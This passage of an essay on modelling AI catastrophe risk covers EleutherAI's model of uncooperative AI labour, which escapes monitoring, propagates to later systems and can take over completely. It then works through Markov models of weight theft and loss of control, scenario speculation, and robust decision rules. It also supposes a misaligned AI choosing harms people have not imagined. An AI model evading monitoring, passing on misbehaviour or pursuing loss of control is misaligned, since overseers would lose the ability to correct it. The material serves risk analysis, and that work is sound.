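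Small increases in leakage matter even more. Solving the published equations with 7% leakage instead of 6.2% gives uncooperative labour a long-run share of about 32%. At roughly 8%, it takes over completely. EleutherAI's calibration gives a range of 6.2% to 8.3% for leakage from human labour, and its central case assumes the same rate for AI labour, so the range includes both outcomes. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation for general readers, also warns that small changes can lead to a full takeover in the model.

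EleutherAI also ran a Monte Carlo simulation that drew seven inputs independently and discarded combinations in which the share of misbehaviour covered by monitoring would currently be changing by more than ten percentage points a year. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the remaining cases. This 35% can be read as a probability of success only if one accepts the input ranges, and at least one range is debatable. The simulation never drew a self-propagation value below 0.85, so it excluded the rescue that requires a value of 0.7.

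In the simulated cases, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today when AI labour catches up with human labour, and falls to 29% if it is higher. Every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same, so low observed misbehaviour could never prove that things were going well.

EleutherAI acknowledges the model's limits. Only weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments support several of the most important inputs, including leakage, self-propagation and the balance between monitoring and evasion. The model keeps leakage constant, assumes that corrections never hit cooperative labour by mistake, and leaves out any policy response to rising misbehaviour. It is also less reliable above 10%, where its central result lies.

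The most consequential assumption is probably that all the misbehaviour observed today can pass itself on to later systems. EleutherAI acknowledges that this isn't true now, but assumes it to crudely represent what it expects later. If only a tenth can, the long-run share falls from 25% to about 1.5%, a larger improvement than any in the table.

### When the structure is wrong

EleutherAI's assumption about misbehaviour concerns the model's structure, so testing the inputs one by one would not have revealed how much it matters. The five-state example also makes a structural assumption, that the process never moves directly from Normal to Catastrophe. Doubling the probability of that move leaves it at zero. But by the formula for small changes, the risk is more sensitive to this probability than to any other, and each percentage point added to it raises the risk by about 18 points. This is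 because the process spends many quarters in Normal, and a direct move to Catastrophe removes every chance of recovery.

Such a route isn't hard to imagine. People might use an AI system they fully control to start an epidemic, with no theft or loss of control beforehand. Here is how that omission compares with other changes to the structure, leaving the original numbers as they were:

| Change to the structure | Eventual risk |
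|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| After the first recovery, later losses of control are half as likely | 19.5% |
| Recovery takes two stages instead of one | 21.1% |
| The process remembers thefts after a loss of control | 22.2% |
| Mild and severe losses of control are separate states | 24.0% |
| There is a direct route to catastrophe, at 1% a quarter | 35.3% |
| No lasting safety is possible | 100% |

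The two-stage recovery makes the chance of regaining control depend on how long an episode has lasted. In the original table that chance is 30% in every quarter, but real recoveries probably involve several steps. Epidemiologists solve the same problem with infectious periods by dividing the illness into successive stages, a method they call the linear chain trick. With two stages and the same average recovery time, a quick recovery is less likely. The effect on the risk estimate is small, and separating mild from severe episodes matters more.

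Learning after the first recovery is a feedback, because earlier events change later probabilities. It makes little difference in this example, but leaving out a feedback can be a serious mistake. In EleutherAI's model, monitoring gets worse as the uncooperative pool grows. If monitoring kept covering half of all misbehaviour, the long-run uncooperative share would be about 16% instead of 25%.

In an exploratory test, EleutherAI also let leakage and self-propagation vary over time. The share of good outcomes fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on how large and extreme the swings were. A temporary advantage for uncooperative AI can do permanent damage, while a temporary disadvantage adds little lasting safety.

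A Monte Carlo interval covers these errors only if the simulation includes them. Suppose experts know all eight probabilities in the original table to within a tenth of their values. Every simulated risk then lies between 15.8% and 26.2%. Adding a direct route with a 1% chance per quarter to the original table raises the risk to 35.3%, far above that range. Running ten million simulations instead of ten thousand wouldn't help, because every run would leave out the same route.

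### Searching for scenarios nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a routine for finding missing scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has thought of yet. One group writes detailed stories about how AI could cause a disaster, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. An agency publishes the results, and the process starts again with a new story. Each round should add at least one previously unimagined catastrophe to those people have imagined.

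This approach is based on an American exercise on terrorism insurance. In one case, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a specified street corner in Atlanta. Nothing like it had happened, but the description included the wind direction and the amount of explosive, so the insurers could work out which of their customers the bomb would affect.

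For each type of catastrophe, let λ be the yearly rate and ξ the average loss. The expected yearly loss is the sum of λ · ξ over all types. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and picks up only a share π of each imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by

Σ (1 − π) · λ · ξ

and its variance is too low as well, by

Σ (1 − π) · λ · (σ² + ξ²)

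where σ² is the variance of the loss from a single event. Because the average loss is squared, omitting rare and enormous events does the most damage to the variance. A $10 billion disaster with a rate of 10% a year and a $1 trillion disaster with a rate of 0.1% both add $1 billion to the expected yearly loss. If the size of each loss is fixed, leaving out the second removes a hundred times as much variance. The analyst then has an estimate that is too low and too much confidence in it.

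These formulas measure the error against the underwriters' estimates, which could themselves be wrong. A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is, even though every added detail makes that exact sequence less likely. This is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters apart, so that the underwriters feel free to give a frightening story a probability close to zero. The stories also mustn't overlap, or the sum will include the same disaster twice.

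Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They model catastrophes as independent events that arrive at a constant rate, but one disaster could set off others. The scenario writers may share blind spots. A misaligned AI system might deliberately choose a kind of harm that people had not imagined, so the researchers suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret. They do not test the method on AI in the paper, and they say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to try it.

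In an MDP, each scenario would be a path through the states. If the transition table has no such path, the analyst has to add a state or a transition and ask experts for the new probabilities. Some scenarios will still be missing, which Carpenter and colleagues take as given. An analyst could represent these by adding a direct transition from Normal to Catastrophe. A 0.1% probability per quarter for this transition would raise the eventual risk from 20.6% to 22.3%, and 0.5% would raise it to 28.7%. Experts would have little evidence for choosing between those probabilities, but leaving it at zero would mean assuming that the list of scenarios is complete.

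## Choosing an action when the probabilities are uncertain

A developer has to act even if nobody can say how dangerous AI is. In the five-state example, a developer in the Normal state can carry on or strengthen security. Strengthening security halves the quarterly chance of theft to 1.5%, but it may slow the work that would end the danger, which would lower d, the quarterly chance of reaching Safe, below 2%.

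### Solving the example's choice

Take the lowest long-run chance of catastrophe as the goal. The equations for the other two states do not depend on the choice, so we can write both in terms of N, the risk from Normal:

L = 0.75 N + 0.25

W = 0.375 L + 0.125 = 0.28125 N + 0.21875

Putting these into the equation for strengthening security gives

(0.025 + d) N = 0.015 W + 0.01 L = 0.01172 N + 0.00578

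N = 0.00578 / (0.01328 + d)

If d stays at 2%, the risk is 17.4%, which is lower than the 20.6% from carrying on. If d falls to 1%, the risk is 24.8%, and the developer should have carried on. The two actions are equally risky when d is about 1.48%.

A quicker way to find that point is to compare how much each outcome changes the risk. Preventing a theft keeps the process in Normal instead of Weights stolen, which lowers the risk by 7.1 percentage points (27.7% minus 20.6%). Missing a move to Safe raises it by 20.6 points, so one missed move cancels the benefit of almost three prevented thefts. Security lowers the chance of theft by 1.5 points a quarter, so it breaks even if it also lowers the chance of reaching Safe by 1.5 × 7.1 / 20.6, or about 0.52 points.

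To settle the choice, experts would have to tell a 1% quarterly chance of reaching Safe from a 2% one. As the calculation for theft showed, doing that from data takes hundreds of observations, and the world reaches Safe at most once. It is probably better to ask whether the extra security would slow the work that ends the danger by more than about 25%. Someone who knows how an AI company divides its staff and computing power could at least begin to answer that.

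### When time and lost benefits count

The answer also depends on the period. Over ten years, the risks for a developer who sticks to one action are:

| | Ten-year risk | Long-run risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Strengthen security, d = 2% | 10.6% | 17.4% |
| Strengthen security, d = 1% | 12.1% | 24.8% |

With a ten-year limit, strengthening security is better at both values of d. If d is 1%, carrying on is better only when the limit is longer than about 18 years, because many of the catastrophes that the slowdown causes come late.

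Counting the benefits lost by waiting strengthens the case for carrying on. The process takes an average of 32.4 quarters to reach Safe or Catastrophe if the developer carries on, 36.9 with stronger security and a d of 2%, and 52.7 with stronger security and a d of 1%. Stronger security lengthens the wait even when it causes no slowdown, because in this example a world with stolen weights reaches Safe faster. If each quarter of waiting does 0.5% as much harm as a catastrophe, perhaps because new medicines arrive later, the break-even value of d rises from 1.48% to 1.9%. If each quarter does more than about 0.7% as much harm, the developer should carry on even if security causes no slowdown.

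Experts on AI security can't settle how much a delay to a medicine matters compared with a catastrophe, so the people responsible for the decision should openly state the relative weight they give to each.

### What is worth measuring first

The calculation of 1.48% is an example of *break-even analysis*: find the value of an uncertain input at which the best action changes, and then ask only which side of it the truth lies on. It is also a cheap test of whether a disputed number matters. How much of the theft risk security removes seems important, for example, but the break-even point moves slowly with it:

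| Share of thefts that security prevents | Lowest acceptable d |
|---|---|
| One in ten | 1.9% |
| Half | 1.5% |
| All | 1.0% |

Even perfect security would only just be worth halving the chance of reaching Safe.

The *value of information* measures how much better a decision would be, on average, if the decision-maker learned something before acting. Suppose that d is equally likely to be 1% or 2%. Without further information, carrying on is best, with a risk of 20.6%. A developer who learned the true value would carry on if it was 1% and strengthen security if it was 2%, for an average risk of 19.0%. Learning d therefore reduces the risk by 1.6 percentage points on average. A study that gave the right answer only three times in four would still reduce it by 0.7 points.

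Taking time to study the question adds little risk. If d is 2%, carrying on for a year before strengthening security adds about half a percentage point of risk. If d is 1%, carrying on was the right choice anyway, so the delay adds none. A one-year study would be well worth doing if it were conclusive.

Other inputs may be more uncertain and still less worth measuring. In each row of the next table, a second input is uncertain as well as d, its two values are equally likely, and everything else is as before:

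| Second uncertain input, per quarter | Value of learning it | Value of learning d |
|---|---|---|
| Theft: 1% or 10% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Catastrophe after a theft: 0.1% or 10% | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

The range for d spans only a factor of two, while the others span factors of ten and a hundred. But learning more about theft rarely changes what the developer should do. Ranking inputs by how much they move the risk estimate is a poor way to choose what to research here, because a developer can lower the risk only by acting differently.

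### Three rules for unknown probabilities

*Equal weighting* averages each action's risk over the two values of d. This treats the values as equally likely, a judgement that some people may not want to make. Two other rules don't require that judgement. The *worst-case* rule chooses the action whose highest possible risk is lowest. For each value of d, an action's regret is the gap between its risk and that of the best action, and *minimax regret* chooses the action whose largest regret is smallest.

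| | Risk if d = 2% | Risk if d = 1% | Worst case | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 20.6% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 3.2 points | 20.6% |
| Strengthen security | 17.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 4.3 points | 21.1% |

All three rules favour carrying on, though equal weighting does so by only half a point. An analyst who averaged the two values of d first and ran the model at 1.5% would get 20.4% and recommend the opposite. As with disagreeing experts, the analyst should run the model at each value and then average the results.

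The rules give different answers if the lower value of d is 1.2% instead of 1%. Strengthening security then has a risk of 22.9% in the bad case, and the worst-case rule still favours carrying on. But the average risk for stronger security falls to 20.1% and its largest regret to 2.3 points, so the other two rules now favour strengthening.

Small changes to the example show a weakness in each rule. The worst-case rule uses only the bad end of the range, so a single expert who thinks d could be 1.2% determines the choice, even if everyone else is sure it is 2%. Equal weighting depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the values are again 1% and 2%, adding 1.8% as a third lowers the average for stronger security to 20.2%, which is enough to reverse the recommendation even though nobody has learned anything new.

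Adding an action that nobody would take can change which action is best under minimax regret. Suppose the developer could also try a gamble with a 15% risk if d is 2% and a 40% risk if d is 1%. The gamble's largest regret is 19.4 percentage points, too high for it to be chosen. But 15% is now the lowest risk available when d is 2%, so regret in that case is measured against it. This raises the largest regret from carrying on to 5.6 points, and strengthening security becomes the minimax regret choice.

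For a decision like this one, averaging with stated weights seems the most defensible of the three, because people can challenge the weights. The worst-case rule makes more sense when a mistake would be fatal and the range of possible probabilities is well supported, but the second condition is hard to meet for AI.

### Robust MDPs

The worst-case rule extends to models in which every transition is uncertain. In a *robust MDP*, each row of the transition table can be any member of an *uncertainty set*, and an imaginary adversary picks the member that does the most harm. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, worked out how to solve such models. Written for catastrophe risk, the worst-case Bellman equation is

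h(s) = minimum over actions a of [ maximum over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · h(s′) ]

where U(s, a) is the set of possible rows for state s and action a. The developer picks the action with the lowest risk, knowing that the adversary will then pick the worst row. Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this takes hardly more computing than the ordinary equation. Their results for an unlimited future assume a discount factor below 1, which the example doesn't have, but their version with a deadline covers a ten-year risk.

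The shape of the uncertainty set matters a great deal. The obvious choice is an interval for each probability, but Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty badly and lead to very cautious policies. An interval for each entry allows every dangerous probability in a row to be at its upper limit at once. They prefer to limit how far the whole row p may be from a reference row q, for instance by requiring

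Σ p(s′) · ln( p(s′) / q(s′) ) ≤ γ

where γ here is a chosen limit and not the discount factor. A row can then have one extreme entry, but it has less room for others.

With data, an analyst can set the limit so that the set contains the true row with, for example, 95% confidence. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give the resulting guarantee as an exercise: the probability that the policy does at least as well as its calculated worst case is at least the probability that the set contains the true probabilities. For AI catastrophe, the sets would come from experts' ranges, and if those are too narrow, the guarantee fails.

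Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies on simulated problems about when to stop a process. At 95% confidence, the robust policy collected about 15% less reward than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were right, and more than two and a half times as much in the worst case. The two policies chose different actions in only a few states. This trade-off looks good, but Iyengar calls the experiments preliminary, and the result may not carry over to a model where one state matters as much as Normal does.

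### Excess caution

The worst-case equation assumes what Iyengar calls *rectangularity*, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not limit its choices in any other. Iyengar illustrates the problem this can cause with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 others, each blue or green in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, first tells you whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is exactly one in three, however many balls are blue. But under rectangularity, the adversary can assume one number of blue balls for the first announcement and another for the second. If the number of blue balls can be anything from 0 to 60, the calculated chance of red can range from one in nine to certainty.

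The same thing happens in the catastrophe model if one unknown cause affects several transitions. Suppose AI progress will turn out to be either fast or slow. Fast progress ends the danger sooner but makes a loss of control more dangerous:

| Carrying on | Normal to Safe | Loss of control to Catastrophe | Eventual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 4% | 20% | 18.2% |
| Slow progress | 1% | 5% | 21.3% |
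| Independent worst cases | 1% | 20% | 32.9% |

The last row describes an impossible case, because it combines slow progress in Normal with fast progress during a loss of control. A developer who relied on that row would accept a precaution with a known risk of 25%, even though carrying on is safer in both possible worlds.

Rectangularity also lets the adversary choose new probabilities each time the process returns to a state. According to Iyengar, this suits problems where conditions actually change between visits, and it causes no difficulty if the decision-maker must follow a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

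*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that without the assumption, the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves large cases in reasonable time. As a compromise, Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, make every row a fixed mixture of a few underlying factors, so that a change in one factor moves all the rows that use it. The factors must vary independently, which keeps the problem solvable. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policies did better than policies that treat the states as independent, both in the worst case and at the estimated probabilities.

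*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reaches a more sceptical conclusion. It finds that such models fit a one-step equation only if rewards don't depend on the next state, and that in this case they don't give a genuinely different assessment of a policy's performance.

For a five-state model, the analyst can skip these methods and compute the risk of each policy under a dozen complete transition tables, one for each expert or scenario. Using complete tables avoids combining probabilities that cannot all be true together.

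### Learning while acting

A robust MDP treats its uncertainty as fixed, but a developer may learn more about the probabilities over time. A *Bayes-adaptive* MDP models this learning. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which credits the formulation to Duff, describes each state as a pair consisting of the ordinary state and a probability distribution over the possible transition tables. Every step updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The best policy therefore accounts for the value of the information gained from an action as well as what the action would achieve, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains.

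This has two drawbacks. It requires a complete prior over all the transition probabilities, which Nilim and El Ghaoui consider hard to supply in practice. And *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even the best learner typically gets less reward early on than an agent that already knows the probabilities, because the learner has to explore.

In most applications that early loss is small. Grand-Clément gives an example with two buttons. One leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, but you don't know which is which. Both states lead back to the start, so after a single press you know which button to use from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule is to press a button at random every time, which gives an expected discounted reward of 2.37. A policy that learns from its first press gives 4.29.

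Suppose the bad state is absorbing, meaning the learner can never leave it. The learner still finds out which button was wrong, but half the time it finds out by entering that state. The learner's value drops to 2.37, which eliminates the entire advantage of learning. Trial and error works because the learner can try again after an error, which a catastrophe by definition prevents.

The developer has almost as little opportunity to learn when making their own choice. Suppose they strengthen security, think that d is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, and are still in Normal ten years later. This raises the probability that d is 1% only from 50% to 60%, and by then most of the decision's consequences have already happened.

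A developer can learn from anything reversible. It can pay a team to try to steal its weights, measure how many hours its safety researchers lose to new security rules, or count how often it contains an agent that misbehaves in a test. It can update on these results many times before anything irreversible occurs, but it must still judge how far they apply to a real theft or loss of control.

### Whether to use numbers at all

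Some people think probabilities are the wrong tool for this kind of ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) argues for two further quantities, *Belief* and *Plausibility*. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. One side in six definitely has a star, so Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two sides definitely have no star, so Plausibility is 4/6. Someone asked for a probability might reasonably say 1/3, but that number doesn't show that three sides are still unseen.

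Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers [C, N, I] that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe C, certainty of no catastrophe N, and ignorance I. He takes the stated probability to be C / (C + N). An expert who thinks the evidence is complete could then state a probability of 25% based on [0.25, 0.75, 0], and an expert who knows almost nothing could state the same probability based on [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know.

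This helps in deciding what to study. Suppose an expert gives a 50% chance that stronger security would slow safety work by more than a quarter. If that means [0.5, 0.5, 0], more research may not help, but if it means [0.05, 0.05, 0.9], hardly anyone has studied the question and a study could settle it.

It helps less with the choice itself. Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. If everything else they think is ignorance, their joint Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, the result depends on what the analyst does with their disagreement, which accounts for 29% of the total. Dempster's rule removes it and rescales the rest, which gives 4.2% for both quantities. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence,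 while most people who study AI risk have read the same papers. (Lohn offers a different method, logarithmic pooling, for shared evidence.)

Lohn acknowledges that the techniques can produce "strange and varied outcomes" and that experts may be less accurate with them because they have had less practice. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

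He also expects that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policies. That could be a problem, because when ignorance is large, a catastrophe is highly plausible whichever action the developer takes, so a high figure is a reason to worry but doesn't favour either action.

The case for explicit numbers is that people can inspect them. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a tree of the ways AI could cause a disaster. Users set their own probability for each route, see which assumptions their total depends on, and compare their views with other people's. Two people who both put the total at 20% may find that they are worried about completely different routes.

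The model can also help compare actions when its estimate of the total risk is unreliable. If all eight original inputs are wrong by a factor of two in the safe direction, the risk from carrying on is 2.5%, and if they are all wrong in the dangerous direction, it is 66.7%. But the slowdown at which stronger security stops being worthwhile changes much less, from 31% in the first case to 21% in the second. People whose risk estimates differ by a factor of 27 could therefore agree to adopt any security measure that slows safety work by less than a fifth.

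That agreement does not hold under every change to the model's structure. If we add a direct route from Normal to Catastrophe with a 1% chance per quarter, Normal becomes more dangerous (35.3%) than Weights stolen (31.8%). Preventing thefts then raises the risk to 36.5%, even if it doesn't slow safety work. This is absurd, because someone could misuse an AI system just as well after a theft, so the new route should start from Weights stolen too. With that correction, stronger security helps again, but only if it slows safety work by less than about 2%.

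So the developer's choice may depend on a route to catastrophe that the original table left out. The Federation of American Scientists report *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends policies that reduce uncertainty and hold up across several possible futures. In the example, a security measure that takes nothing from safety work would be such a policy, at least once the misuse route is included in both states. A measure that slows safety work by 10% is worth taking under the original table but not the corrected one. A developer considering it would benefit from asking Lohn's two questions about misuse before seeking another estimate of theft.
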